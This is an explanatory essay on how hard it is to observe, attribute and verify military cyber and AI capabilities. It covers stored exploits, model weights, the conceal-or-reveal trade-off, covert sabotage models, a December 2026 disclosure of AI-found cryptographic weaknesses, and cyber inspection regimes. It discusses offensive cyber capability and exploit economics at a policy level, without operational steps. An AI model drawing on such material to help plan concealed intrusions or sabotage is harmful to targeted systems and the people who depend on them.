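# Can Military AI and Cyber Capabilities Be Observed? Verification, Attribution and the Risk of War

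## What makes a software capability hard to observe?

States judge one another's military strength partly by observation. A *capability* is what a state could do with its tools, people and access, as distinct from what it intends to do. During the Cold War, the most important tools were big: missiles, bombers, submarines and the plants that made them. Each side used satellites, sensors and radio interception to watch the other without its cooperation. Negotiators called this equipment *national technical means*. States used it for *verification*, which means checking whether a state has declared its holdings accurately or kept to the limits it promised.

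Armed forces and intelligence services now also hold software tools, which are much harder to observe. One is the *exploit*, code or a technique that uses a flaw in software or hardware to make a system do something its owner did not intend. Another is the trained AI model. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called the *model weights*, until the model performs well, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Training and running a model both require *compute*, or computing power, which engineers measure in chips, operations or electricity.

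The table compares these two with a nuclear missile and a vaccine plant. Vaccine plants have long worried arms controllers because their tanks could also grow biological agents.

| | Missile in a silo | Vaccine plant that could make biological agents | Stored exploit | Trained AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Tens of metres of missile and concrete | One or more buildings | A small file | A file of up to a few terabytes; the data centre behind it is far larger |
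| Signature | Construction work, silo doors, radiation from the warhead | A visible building, with nothing outside to show what grows in the tanks | None before use | None from the file; chips, buildings and power draw during training and heavy use |
| Ease of copying | Needs factories, rare materials and a national programme | Equipment is on sale worldwide; turning an agent into a working weapon remains hard | Seconds | Quick for the file; running it takes suitable chips |
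| Civilian use | Little, though space rockets are close relatives | Extensive | Testing one's own defences | Almost unlimited |
| How long a sighting stays valid | Years | Years for the building; its use can change between visits | Until someone fixes the flaw, which may be days or years away | Until the next update or a better set of tools |

*Concluding Observations*, Harris's closing chapter in a 2016 volume from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, ranked nuclear, biological and information technology from easiest to hardest to govern. Some fifteen countries had plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. Exporting states controlled exports of more than 125 pathogens and toxins, and nine categories of equipment, that could be used in a biological weapons programme. Most cyber weapons needed no special materials or facilities.

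Large objects can look alike in a photograph, but inspectors can usually measure something else to tell them apart. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors distinguished the two with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads, as Fujimoto and Benz (2026) recount in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They argue that AI has no comparable measurement that experts on both sides would accept as evidence of what a model will do.

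A photograph of a silo field shows that the missiles exist, who owns them and what they are for, because the owner is whoever governs the land and civilian rockets are not launched from hardened silos. It also gives some idea of the missiles' quality, since the size of a silo limits the size of the missile inside. With software, an observer can know one of these things and still have to guess at the other three.

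### Existence

A stored exploit needs no guards or access road, and it can sit on a laptop that never connects to a network. The exploits that governments prize most rely on a *zero-day*, a flaw that the defender does not yet know about and so has not fixed. Outsiders learn of a zero-day mostly when somebody uses it. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) cites Google's count of 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025. That count is a minimum for how many existed, because outsiders cannot tell how many more went unused.

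Even the owner of a software capability can lose track of who has it, because copying a file, unlike stealing a warhead, leaves nothing missing. Over three years, Peter Williams, a general manager at a US defence contractor, stole at least eight exploit components that the firm reserved for the US government and select allies. According to the Justice Department, Williams sold them to a Russian broker that advertises to customers including the Russian government. The department announced an 87-month prison sentence in February 2026.

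AI models are bulkier, but still small compared with weapons. Aspen Digital, the Aspen Institute's technology programme, describes an Alibaba model with 2.4 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the model would take up 2.4 terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive.

An AI model can also gain a skill without any project for a spy to discover. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that found software flaws and wrote working exploits for them far better than its predecessors. Anthropic had not trained it to do so. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) explains that the ability came with better reasoning about code and greater autonomy. A foreign intelligence service looking for an AI hacking programme might have found only ordinary product development.

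### Quality

An observer who learns only that a rival holds an iPhone exploit knows little about which phones the rival can attack. An exploit works only against particular versions of a particular target, and a single update can stop it from working on a phone. Google Threat Intelligence Group, the company's team for tracking hackers, found that a kit called DarkSword combines six flaws and works on versions 18.4 to 18.7 of the iPhone's operating system. An earlier kit, Coruna, covers versions 13.0 to 17.2.1, and most, possibly all, of the flaws it uses now have fixes, according to Help Net Security's *Coruna*.

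This dependence is greater for attacks on industrial machinery. In *Governance of Information Technology and Cyber Weapons*, another chapter of the 2016 volume, Lin stresses that the attacker needs accurate, detailed and recent information about the target, and sometimes a faithful replica to practise on. Without that information, the weapon may have no effect.

How long an exploit lasts is disputed. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) examined more than 200 exploits and put the average life of the underlying flaws, from private discovery to public disclosure, at 6.9 years. Outsiders rediscovered about 5.7 percent of the flaws each year. A quarter became public within a year and a half, and exploits bought from third parties lasted 1.4 years on average, according to Threatpost's account of the study. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group,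 Study Finds*, an exploit seller said a year was more accurate, within a range of one month to three years.

Those figures predate AI systems that search for flaws, and they are probably too high now. In *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) reviewed a decade of public records and found that disclosures more than doubled in 2026. Severe bugs that had survived ten years or more in widely used code were disclosed several times as often as before, but the time from disclosure to attack had not noticeably changed.

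It is harder to tell whether attackers' stockpiles of exploits have shrunk. Mosk studied Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave a group of large US firms early access to Mythos Preview. Those firms more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to Chinese and Russian firms without access. The probability that attackers were already exploiting a flaw when it became public fell by about 70 percent relative to Chinese firms. But the number of exploited flaws did not change relative to large non-Chinese firms, which suggests that most of the extra fixes were for flaws that nobody was exploiting. Neither measure would count an exploit that its owner was saving for a war.

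Software flaws also stay secret for less time than they used to. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes a developer whose AI agents found a flaw from only a rough idea of what it concerned, and who could have exploited it well before the public fix. Healey and Daniel (2026) argue in *After the Flood* that the US government should change how it decides which zero-days to keep because of the surge of discoveries. A rival's arsenal can lose much of its value without any sign visible to outsiders, and the rival may not find out until it tests an exploit against the current software.

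An AI model's capability is hard to observe because its performance depends on its instructions, the tools it can use and the compute it is allowed, so a test score measures the model and its setup together. On ExploitBench, a US government test in which models write exploits, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, while the strongest public model from another US developer scored 40.7. In a British government test, it completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in three of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders. But when Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer program curl, ran the model on curl's 178,000 lines of code, he judged the results no more advanced than those of existing tools. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reported his verdict and, in the same issue, described a Microsoft system that coordinates several models and had found 16 new vulnerabilities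 in Windows networking code.

These results need not contradict one another, since the testers used different targets and set-ups. But they show that "the model is good at hacking" conveys little without details of the test. All of these testers also had access to the systems they tested, which a foreign government often lacks. An article in Lawfare, a national security publication, points out that restricted release makes a developer's claims difficult to verify. Open-weight models are easier to check because anyone can download them. British and American government testers examined one such model, the Chinese Kimi K3, and placed it significantly below the newest frontier models on preliminary cyber tests. Even that finding applies only to the version they had, with the tools they gave it, and an update can change the system the following week.

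### Ownership

*Attribution* means establishing who is responsible for an intrusion or attack, and with what confidence. The owner of a missile silo is rarely in doubt, but several groups may use the same exploit within a year. Google's researchers first saw the exploit kit Coruna in February 2025, when a surveillance company's customer was using it. By July a suspected Russian espionage group was using it on Ukrainian websites, and in December it appeared on fake Chinese gambling and cryptocurrency sites. DarkSword has also had multiple users, including commercial surveillance vendors and suspected state groups, with targets in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. An analyst who recovers a copy of either kit therefore learns much more about what it does than about who sent it.

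According to Lin, attribution is hardest when the weapon is new and there is no record for comparison, when the attacker has covered every track, and when the victim needs an answer quickly. Lin considers it often much easier when those conditions do not hold. However, nearly all the evidence for attribution comes from a weapon's use, so an exploit that nobody has launched yet has left no earlier victims or server logs for an investigator to match.

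AI skill spreads in a similar way. Lbath and colleagues found that once closed systems had shown they could find and confirm real software flaws without human help, open-weight models could do the same within months. After that, having the skill no longer identifies a particular actor.

### Purpose

Lin describes a cyber weapon as having two parts, a penetration that gets into the system and a payload that does something there. Only the payload distinguishes spying from sabotage, and an operator with a communications channel can update it remotely. A defender who finds *pre-positioned access*, a hidden foothold that an intruder keeps in a network for later spying or sabotage, therefore usually cannot tell which of the two to expect. The government behind the intrusion may not have decided yet, since it may want to keep both options.

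An AI model's purpose is ambiguous from the start because the same abilities can serve attack and defense. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to the Glasswing firms for defensive work, yet the model's report on a flaw comes with a working exploit. The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes this overlap in general terms and leaves open whether attackers or defenders will gain more from it.

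Long-range missiles were once hard to tell from space rockets, because in the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed both in much the same way. By the 1970s they had moved the missiles into remote, hardened silos to survive an attack, while space rockets stayed above ground and used liquid fuel. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe use this history to show that policy choices, more than physics, produced the visible difference (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, 2025). They use the term "distinguishability" for how easily military technology can be told from civilian technology. They find very little of it in AI, where software that optimises a supply chain can also coordinate a swarm of drones.

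### Limits of the contrast

States also hide parts of their nuclear forces. Missile submarines are designed to patrol undetected, and mobile launchers move between photographs. Harris notes that nuclear material leaves detectable traces, but work on the non-nuclear parts of a bomb has no obvious signature. Treaties have helped to fill such gaps in what outsiders can observe, but New START, which limited US and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026. Still, nuclear states mostly conceal the position or exact number of familiar weapons, and outsiders can put rough bounds on the total from the factories and the nuclear material.

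Software sometimes leaves traces. Lin reports that Stuxnet, the worm that destroyed about a thousand Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, had earlier been tested at Dimona, the Israeli nuclear complex. Large-scale AI needs chips, buildings and a great deal of electricity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) examines what states could check in that computing infrastructure, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tries to infer what a chip is doing from the current it draws. Such measurements of hardware do not necessarily show how capable the resulting model is.

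Commercial pressure also makes some capabilities visible. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI breakthroughs to be fairly visible because private companies make most of them, and Anthropic announced Mythos Preview publicly. Vaynman and Volpe also warn that visible commercial activity could hide military work.

### From concealment to crisis

These gaps affect decisions about war and peace. A state conceals a capability, often because revealing it would make it ineffective, so its rival's intelligence services have to estimate what they cannot see. When an intrusion is discovered, that estimate influences the rival's judgement of who did it and why, and leaders in a crisis then act on that judgement.

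The worst thing a state could do is attack first. A state launches a *preemptive attack* because it believes that the enemy is about to strike, and a *preventive attack* because it expects the enemy to be stronger later. An unexplained foothold in the networks that direct nuclear forces could add to the fear of an imminent strike. A report that a rival is close to a decisive advance in AI could add to the fear that the rival will soon be stronger. The RAND political scientist Karl Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, considers preventive attack the path to conflict most relevant to the AI race.

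Mueller holds that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more here than the actual rate of progress. Sarah Kreps, in the same collection, sees the main danger as a long period in which states are unsure of one another's capabilities and intentions. Neither thinks such doubt naturally leads to war. Mueller points out that deterrence would also have to fail, because leaders would have to conclude that force was a good answer to their problem. Mueller also notes that wars between states have been rare over the past eighty years, even though animosity between them has been common.

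## Why do states hide some capabilities and reveal others?

A government that knows what its rival's weapons can do may back down in a dispute, spend money on defences or decide not to attack. But it may also work out how to defeat those weapons. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) describe a trade-off between revealing a secret capability for political advantage and concealing it so that it still works in wartime.

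The trade-off is mild for most weapons, such as tanks, because they still work after an enemy learns about them. Green and Long study clandestine capabilities, which may fail completely once an adversary learns of them. They argue that a state is more likely to signal such a capability when it has or could build a substitute, and when it doubts that the adversary could produce a countermeasure.

Some of their evidence comes from the Cold War at sea. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking the Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. As Green and Long recounted in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (2017), American leaders kept this secret because they feared that the Soviets would respond, for instance by making their submarines quieter. After a spy ring gave the secret away, the Soviets did respond, and the United States needed years to recover even part of its ability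 to track them.

The leak was in effect an accidental experiment, so it is good evidence of the harm disclosure does. It is weaker evidence of any political benefit the Americans gave up by staying silent. Nobody knows whether an announcement in the 1960s would have made Soviet leaders more cautious or just led them to start on quieter submarines sooner.

Green and Long also contrast two American decisions of the 1980s. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States had a programme called CANOPY WING for disrupting Soviet military command, including control of nuclear forces. Washington did not reveal it to Moscow, apparently because Soviet engineers could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily. But after Soviet forces shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983, the Reagan administration revealed intercepted Soviet air defence communications to show that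 Moscow was lying about the incident. This disclosure probably risked less, because this kind of interception was hardly unique and the Soviet Air Defence Forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their codes and procedures. Both explanations rely partly on guesses about motives.

A rival that learns of a capability may also copy it. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discuss this risk of technological diffusion in *Correspondence*, an exchange in which Green and Long reply to Allison and Herzog. Copying can undermine the simple advice to reveal whatever the adversary cannot counter, because if nobody has a defence, a state whose weapon is copied may soon face it too. The risk is greater for software, given how quickly open-weight AI models have followed closed ones in finding flaws.

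Mahnken (2020) notes in *Selective Disclosure* that classification rules and acquisition procedures sometimes determine by default whether a government hides or reveals a capability. Secrecy also limits who can weigh the options. Green and Long report that even in classified American war games, many players lack clearance for the most secret programmes. The organisers ask them to trust that these weapons, which one wargamer called "magic pixie dust", exist and will work.

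### Why a detailed cyber threat disarms itself

*Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) puts nuclear weapons and cyber operations at opposite ends of this trade-off. Soviet leaders could parade missiles through Red Square and let satellites photograph their bases, because knowing about a missile does little to help an enemy stop it, and a single one that gets through can destroy a capital. A nuclear state can therefore prove its strength without losing it.

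Suppose instead that a government wants a concession, and its only leverage is hidden access to the rival's power grid. If it only announces that it can do serious damage, the threat looks like a bluff, because a government with no access could announce the same thing. To be believed, it has to give details, such as which control system it has entered and which flaw it used. But once it does, the rival's engineers know what to patch or disconnect.

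A state threatening a cyberattack and its target might both prefer a deal in which the target hears the details of the attack and then makes the concession, but the target cannot credibly promise to leave the flaw open while they bargain. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the *cyber commitment problem*. They compare it to Japan's position before Pearl Harbor. Japan could not warn Washington of what it was able to do, because the United States would have dispersed its fleet and prepared for the attack.

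They conclude that cyber operations are much better for "winning" than for "warning". They count successful spying and covert sabotage as winning, as well as victory in battle. Warning means convincing an adversary that it will suffer if it takes, or fails to take, some action. Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but software makers patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery. A zero-day that sells for hundreds of thousands of dollars is worth almost nothing once it is public.

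A vague threat can still have some effect, because a weak state that makes one may be mistaken for a strong one. The United States has long said that it will respond to cyberattacks at a time and place of its choosing, with whatever instruments it thinks appropriate. Gartzke and Lindsay interpret this as an attempt to make the threat more credible by relying on American forces that remain effective even after adversaries learn about them.

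They also allow some exceptions. A reputation for skill may discourage serious attacks, even if it doesn't settle any particular dispute. The United States probably gained such a reputation from the exposure of Stuxnet and from Edward Snowden's leaks, although officials had wanted neither and lost valuable methods through both. An attacker can also reveal a flaw that takes a long time to fix and still have a usable threat in the meantime, as with radio-activated implants in hardware that engineers cannot easily reach. Ransomware can also force victims to pay, provided that paying costs them less than investigating or reinstalling the system. The criminals lose little by announcing the attack because they have already locked the machines.

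### A worked illustration

Whether a state should reveal a capability depends heavily on how much of the capability's value survives disclosure. Let G be the political gain from revealing it, w the chance of war, W its value in that war, and s the share of that value that survives disclosure. The expected loss from revealing the capability is w(1 − s)W, and the state should reveal it if G is greater than this loss.

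| | Missile | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Wartime value, W | 100 | 100 |
| Share that survives disclosure, s | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Cost of disclosure if the chance of war is 0.1 | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Cost of disclosure if the chance of war is 0.5 | 2.5 | 47.5 |

If the chance of war is one in ten, the exploit has to bring 19 times as much political gain as the missile before revealing it makes sense. A state gives up more by revealing an exploit as war becomes more likely, so it may have the strongest reason to hide the exploit when its rival most wants to know about it. But the political gain would probably also rise in a crisis, so a crisis could either strengthen or weaken the case for revealing the exploit.

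Green and Long's two conditions fit into the same formula. A slow adversary raises s, and a good substitute lowers W because the state loses less if the weapon stops working. Exploits also expire on their own. If there is an even chance that somebody will fix the flaw before any war begins, the expected loss from disclosure halves, from 9.5 to 4.75. A state that expects AI bug-hunting to wipe out its stockpile therefore has less to lose by showing an exploit or using one early.

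The calculation overstates what a state gains by revealing an exploit, because it treats the political gain, G, as independent of s. A rival that has already patched its systems has little left to fear. If Gartzke and Lindsay are right, disclosure usually destroys the threat along with the weapon, so G is small too.

### Revealing the effect and hiding the method

A state can try to escape the trade-off by showing what a weapon does while concealing how it works. Green and Long think the United States did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. French intelligence had obtained the "Farewell Dossier", which revealed most of the KGB's efforts to collect Western technology. The United States allegedly used it to feed Soviet collectors misleading technical information. Moscow could learn that stealth was real without learning enough to defeat it, and in 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of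 a Soviet system that could. Green and Long say only that this may have strengthened deterrence, which is harder to establish.

Demonstrating a capability without revealing how it works is harder with software. A state can fly an aircraft past observers without revealing its design, but after a cyberattack the target still has the affected machine, and the target's engineers can examine it.

States sometimes accept the loss that comes with revealing a capability. In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu use formal models and historical cases to identify three situations in which a state might reveal a secret weapon during a crisis. It may do so in place of direct military action, to reduce the risk in a contest of brinkmanship, or to compensate for weakness on the battlefield. A rival should therefore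 be careful about reading a sudden revelation as a sign of confidence, since the government behind it may have few other options.

Mahnken focuses on a more manipulative use of disclosure. He defines selective disclosure as an attempt to provoke a reaction, such as wasteful spending on countermeasures. He suggests that the United States could reveal abandoned projects it knows are dead ends, or hint at capabilities that do not exist. He thinks leaders should ask how much the competitor cares about the capability, how its bureaucracy would react, how quickly and at what expense it could respond, and how easily the United States could then take the next step.

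Mahnken also recognises that hiding too much is dangerous, because a rival that does not know about real American weapons may overrate its own chances and feel emboldened to use force. Bluffing makes that mistake harder to correct, since rivals have good reason to doubt the real weapons of a government known for advertising imaginary ones. Mahnken recommends scepticism about Chinese and Russian weapons that look too good to be true.

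### Sabotage that makes a rival doubt itself

Some operations have their political effect only while the target is unaware of them. Vićić, Davis and Mehta (2025), in *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions*, model a state that secretly makes a rival's weapons programme look less promising than it is. The rival blames its own engineers, decides the programme will probably fail, and gives in to sanctions it would otherwise endure.

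In the model, the rival cannot see its programme's true chance of success, b, only a signal, which one can think of as test results. Without sabotage the signal equals b, and with sabotage it equals b/(1 + γ), where γ is the strength of the distortion. The rival gives up the programme if its estimated chance of success times the programme's value is less than the cost of the sanctions. Because the rival knows that sabotage is possible, it adjusts poor results upwards, and it adjusts them more if it thinks the other state is a capable attacker.

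Suppose that sanctions would impose a loss equal to 30 percent of the programme's value, and that sabotage halves the rival's signal of its chance of success. If sabotage were impossible, the rival would give up whenever its true chance of success was below 0.30. If the rival thinks there is only a 20 percent chance that its opponent is a capable attacker, sabotage makes it give up whenever its true chance is below 0.50. If it is 90 percent sure, the threshold is about 0.32, so sabotage has almost no effect.

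These figures slightly overstate the attacker's advantage. Vićić and colleagues assume that seeing a poor result does not change the rival's suspicion, although sabotage makes poor results more likely. If the rival takes that into account and all values of b are equally likely, the 0.50 falls to 0.45, so the effect is smaller but remains.

An attacker can also be forced to continue its sabotage after the attacks stop benefiting it, because a rival that has come to expect sabotage and adjust for it would become overconfident if the attacks stopped. A reputation for sabotage also hurts innocent states. At the 20 percent suspicion above, the sanctions of a state that cannot sabotage anyone work only below 0.25, instead of below 0.30. This conflicts with the case for building a reputation for cyber skill, because such a reputation may deter attacks but also lets a rival blame its failures on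 sabotage.

The Stuxnet worm is the main example of a hidden capability. Around 2008, scientists at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant could expect up to 10 percent of their centrifuges to fail in normal operation. Perhaps more than 20 percent were failing, yet the instruments showed nothing wrong. The Iranians shut down large blocks of centrifuges and fired scientists. A participant in the operation later said that the planners had wanted the Iranians to blame bad parts, bad engineering or incompetence. Security researchers in Belarus discovered the worm after a coding error let it spread outside Iran.

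Stuxnet is better evidence that sabotage creates self-doubt than that this doubt leads to surrender, since Iran went on enriching uranium. Stuxnet also broke machines, while the sabotage in the model only distorts information.

Vićić and colleagues also apply the distortion model to "left-of-launch" operations, an alleged American effort to disable North Korean missiles with cyber and electronic techniques. Green and Long use the same operations to argue that secrecy preserves the weakness being exploited, because North Korean engineers who understood it could fix it. In the distortion model, secrecy also leads those engineers to blame themselves for the failures. Even a vague rumour of sabotage would undo that effect, though the engineers still would not know what to repair.

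### The cryptography disclosures of December 2026

Outsiders can learn a good deal from a partial disclosure, such as the one that began on December 2, 2026. That day the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. It said AI companies had reported discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid. He declined to name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

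On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with its competitor OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the findings did not affect the new US post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public. They had consulted the US government on what to disclose and when, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

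Outsiders could be fairly confident that the discovery was real, because two competitors had reported it and both were moving up the deadline for replacing their own cryptography by several years, to the first half of 2027. Doing that to support a bluff would be expensive. The British confirmation is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels.

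In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred which algorithms were affected from the list that the NSA had told operators to check for. The list included all elliptic curves, a common basis for web encryption, except two large ones, P-384 and P-521, so it covered the widely used 256-bit curves. The NSA still accepted P-384 and RSA, another common method, as stopgaps. Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography library for the Go programming language, concluded that the 256-bit curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. He also inferred that the attack runs on ordinary computers, since nobody had mentioned progress in building quantum ones.

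This is plausible, but the NSA presented the list as examples of algorithms outside its existing approved sets, so the 256-bit curves might appear there only because its rules already excluded them. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reports that the security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a reliable source that one of those curves was broken, in the cryptographer's sense. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a post in which the chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet company that had received a briefing, advised people to assume that RSA was affected too. He then retreated to telling them to follow the NSA's guidelines (Shostack, 2026, *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*).

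Outsiders could not tell how serious the weaknesses were. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government had said whether the discovery weakened the affected standards or cracked them completely. Outsiders also could not tell who else already had it. Soghoian sees whether the NSA knew first as a key question, and only people with access to classified information can answer it.

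A cryptographic attack is unusual because its owner may be able to prove that it works without revealing how. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a commentary on earlier attacks that Anthropic's models had found, explains that a full attack is very easy to check because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. The owner could even keep the code secret, let a sceptic choose a key, and send back a forged signature. That would hide the method, as the stealth deception did, but reveal which algorithm the attack breaks. A discovery that only makes an attack somewhat faster cannot be demonstrated this way, so experts have to examine the mathematics.

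The companies also had a different reason for secrecy from the owner of an ordinary exploit, who hides it because the target could repair the flaw once it was revealed. Their main danger was that, after a full disclosure, attackers could copy the method long before most defenders had finished the repair. That repair means replacing cryptography across the internet, and the British timetable allows until the end of 2030 even for the highest-priority systems. In July, by contrast, Anthropic had openly described attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a reduced version of the AES cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither attack affected any system in production.

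Vagueness also caused problems. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of seemingly mixed messages in which even security experts struggled to judge the threat. Bitcoin plunged and cybersecurity shares soared. The NSA faced a defender's version of the cyber commitment problem, because advice specific enough to act on also gave rivals a hint about where to look.

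Even the bare announcement helps a rival, because foreign mathematicians learn from it that there is something to find. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third team could do the same. The companies argued that American laboratories are not the only ones, and opposed limits on their research. According to a Reuters report that Soghoian cites, the NSA had already shut down the companies' AI cryptography work and proposed rules for any that continued, including security clearances and a "first look" at the findings. Under such rules the government would control much more of what becomes public, and foreign observers would probably have fewer announcements to learn from.

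## Can inspectors check a cyber arsenal or a military AI system?

When a government announces a discovery, its rivals learn only what it chooses to tell them. Some arms control treaties get around this by letting inspectors look for themselves. Inspectors checking a limit on cyber weapons would first need a definition of a cyber weapon. They would then have to find the weapons, count them, and satisfy the other side that no more existed elsewhere.

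### What a cyber inspector would have to do

By 2021 more than thirty states had offensive cyber capabilities, yet governments had not agreed on what a cyber weapon was. Roguski (2021), in *An Inspection Regime for Cyber Weapons*, examines whether a treaty could regulate any part of such a weapon. One part is the route the code takes to its target. The hackers behind the SolarWinds breach used a software company's update servers, while Stuxnet reached the Natanz plant on an employee's USB drive. Most routes are ordinary civilian technology, and attackers often adapt them to the target, so a treaty has no fixed set of routes to ban.

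An exploit is easier to define. Since 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states coordinate their export controls, has covered "intrusion software", which is roughly software that avoids detection or defeats a computer's protections in order to extract data or run outside instructions. But states that restrict its sale still want to own it, because their police and intelligence services use it. Roguski notes that even governments with a policy of reporting flaws to software makers report only around 90 percent of those they find, and presumably keep the rest. In 2017 the White House cybersecurity coordinator described calls for immediate disclosure as "tantamount to unilateral disarmament".

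Reinhold and Reuter (2024) point out in *Verification in Cyberspace* that an inspector who finds attack software has not proved a violation, because security testers need exploits too. They group traditional verification methods into four categories, and a comparison with chemical weapons shows how little these methods apply to cyberspace.

| What inspectors check | Chemical weapons | Cyber weapons |
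|---|---|---|
| Location | Inspectors visit industrial plants and laboratories | A file can move between countries in seconds, and encryption can make it look like empty disk space |
| Number | Inspectors count equipment and materials | Anyone can copy a file without limit |
| A measurement against a threshold | Inspectors take samples and monitor production | Power use and network traffic are measurable, but they reveal the scale of activity more than its purpose |
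| Trade | States track exports of sensitive chemicals and equipment | Companies, testers and armies buy the same hardware and software |

A treaty could try to count distinct exploits and ignore the copies. A state could give inspectors a *cryptographic hash* of each exploit it owned, which is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. Nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a completely different string. The state could later prove that it had held those exploits all along, but inspectors would learn nothing about any exploit it had left off the list.

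To check that the list was complete, inspectors would have to search everywhere a file could be. Roguski concludes that they would need access to the entire government network, which no state would accept. Even that might not be enough, since contractors also hold exploits, as the Williams theft showed. If the inspectors read the code, their own government would know what to patch, so the inspection would ruin the weapon.

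### Monitoring activity instead of possession

Reinhold and Reuter think thresholds are the most promising of the old methods, because in cyberspace compliance depends more on how people use equipment than on whether they have it. They look for things that monitors could measure from outside, without altering anyone's computers. These include power supply, cooling, network capacity, connections to other networks and maintenance staff, which indicate the size of a facility. A sudden change in these could reveal a new cyber unit. In 2013, the security company Mandiant used the growth of network capacity as one piece of evidence that the Chinese army ran a particular hacking group.

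Monitors could also track what the facility does by recording the metadata of its network traffic, meaning the addresses at each end, the amount of data and the time. They could detect connections to Tor, a service that hides where traffic comes from, and compare traffic with public databases of known flaws to see whether anyone was exploiting them. Each log entry would carry a cryptographic signature that depended on the earlier entries, so the host could not edit one without invalidating all the later ones.

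Companies already use much of this equipment to protect their own networks. Reinhold and Reuter also point out that people designed every rule of cyberspace, so engineers could in principle redesign it to be easier to monitor, which nobody can do with the sea or the air.

The main weakness is that the monitors would cover only the networks they were attached to. A state could launch its attacks from rented servers abroad, or from other people's computers without their knowledge, and the attacks would never appear in even a tamper-proof log. Monitors would also miss zero-days at the time of use. They could search old traffic once a flaw became public, but only if they had stored the content of the traffic as well as the metadata, which is far more intrusive. Even then, attackers can encode an exploit so that common detection methods fail.

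Thresholds also go out of date. Reinhold and Reuter give the example of a ten-kilowatt limit on a facility's power supply. If computing per watt doubled every two and a half years, the limit would permit four times as much computing after five years. A power limit also wouldn't restrict an arsenal of stored exploits, since storing them draws no power.

These measures could show that a state was building up a large cyber force, or catch careless operations from a declared base. But they could not reveal what the force had in reserve, which is what a rival would most want to know in a crisis.

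Specialists are generally pessimistic about doing better. In *Challenges for Cyber Arms Control*, Reinhold, Pleil and Reuter (2023) reviewed the literature and interviewed experts on the obstacles to an agreement. The experts saw no chance for verification, especially because it would be so intrusive. They also doubted that states had the political will, since governments were only beginning to discover how useful cyber tools were. In a release from the business school ESMT Berlin, Pleil said that controlling the weapons themselves would not work and that states should instead ban certain actions.

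The interviews are good evidence of what specialists believe, but weaker evidence that verification is impossible, because the main objection is about how much intrusion states will tolerate, and their tolerance can change.

States can monitor a rule on use, such as an agreement not to attack hospitals, without searching each other's computers, because the victim of an attack will usually notice it. But the victim still has to establish who was responsible. The rule also leaves every arsenal intact, so a state could obey it for twenty years and still have the means to shut down a rival's power grid on the first day of a war.

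### Earlier treaties that once looked unworkable

Inspections have proved possible before where they had seemed unlikely. For most of the Cold War the Soviet Union refused to let foreign inspectors onto its military sites, but it accepted them in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. Chemical weapons posed a problem similar to that of software, because civilian industry uses many of the same materials. The Chemical Weapons Convention dealt with this through a long technical annex that sets out which measurements inspectors may take, who may analyse the samples and how they report the results.

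Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), finds this history encouraging. The United States joined the chemical convention in 1997 and was still destroying its stockpile more than twenty years later, so a slow and expensive start does not prove that a treaty is hopeless. Mittelsteadt also cites Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who considered verification effective if it detected any militarily significant violation early enough to respond and deny the cheater its benefit, a standard inspectors can meet even if they miss small violations.

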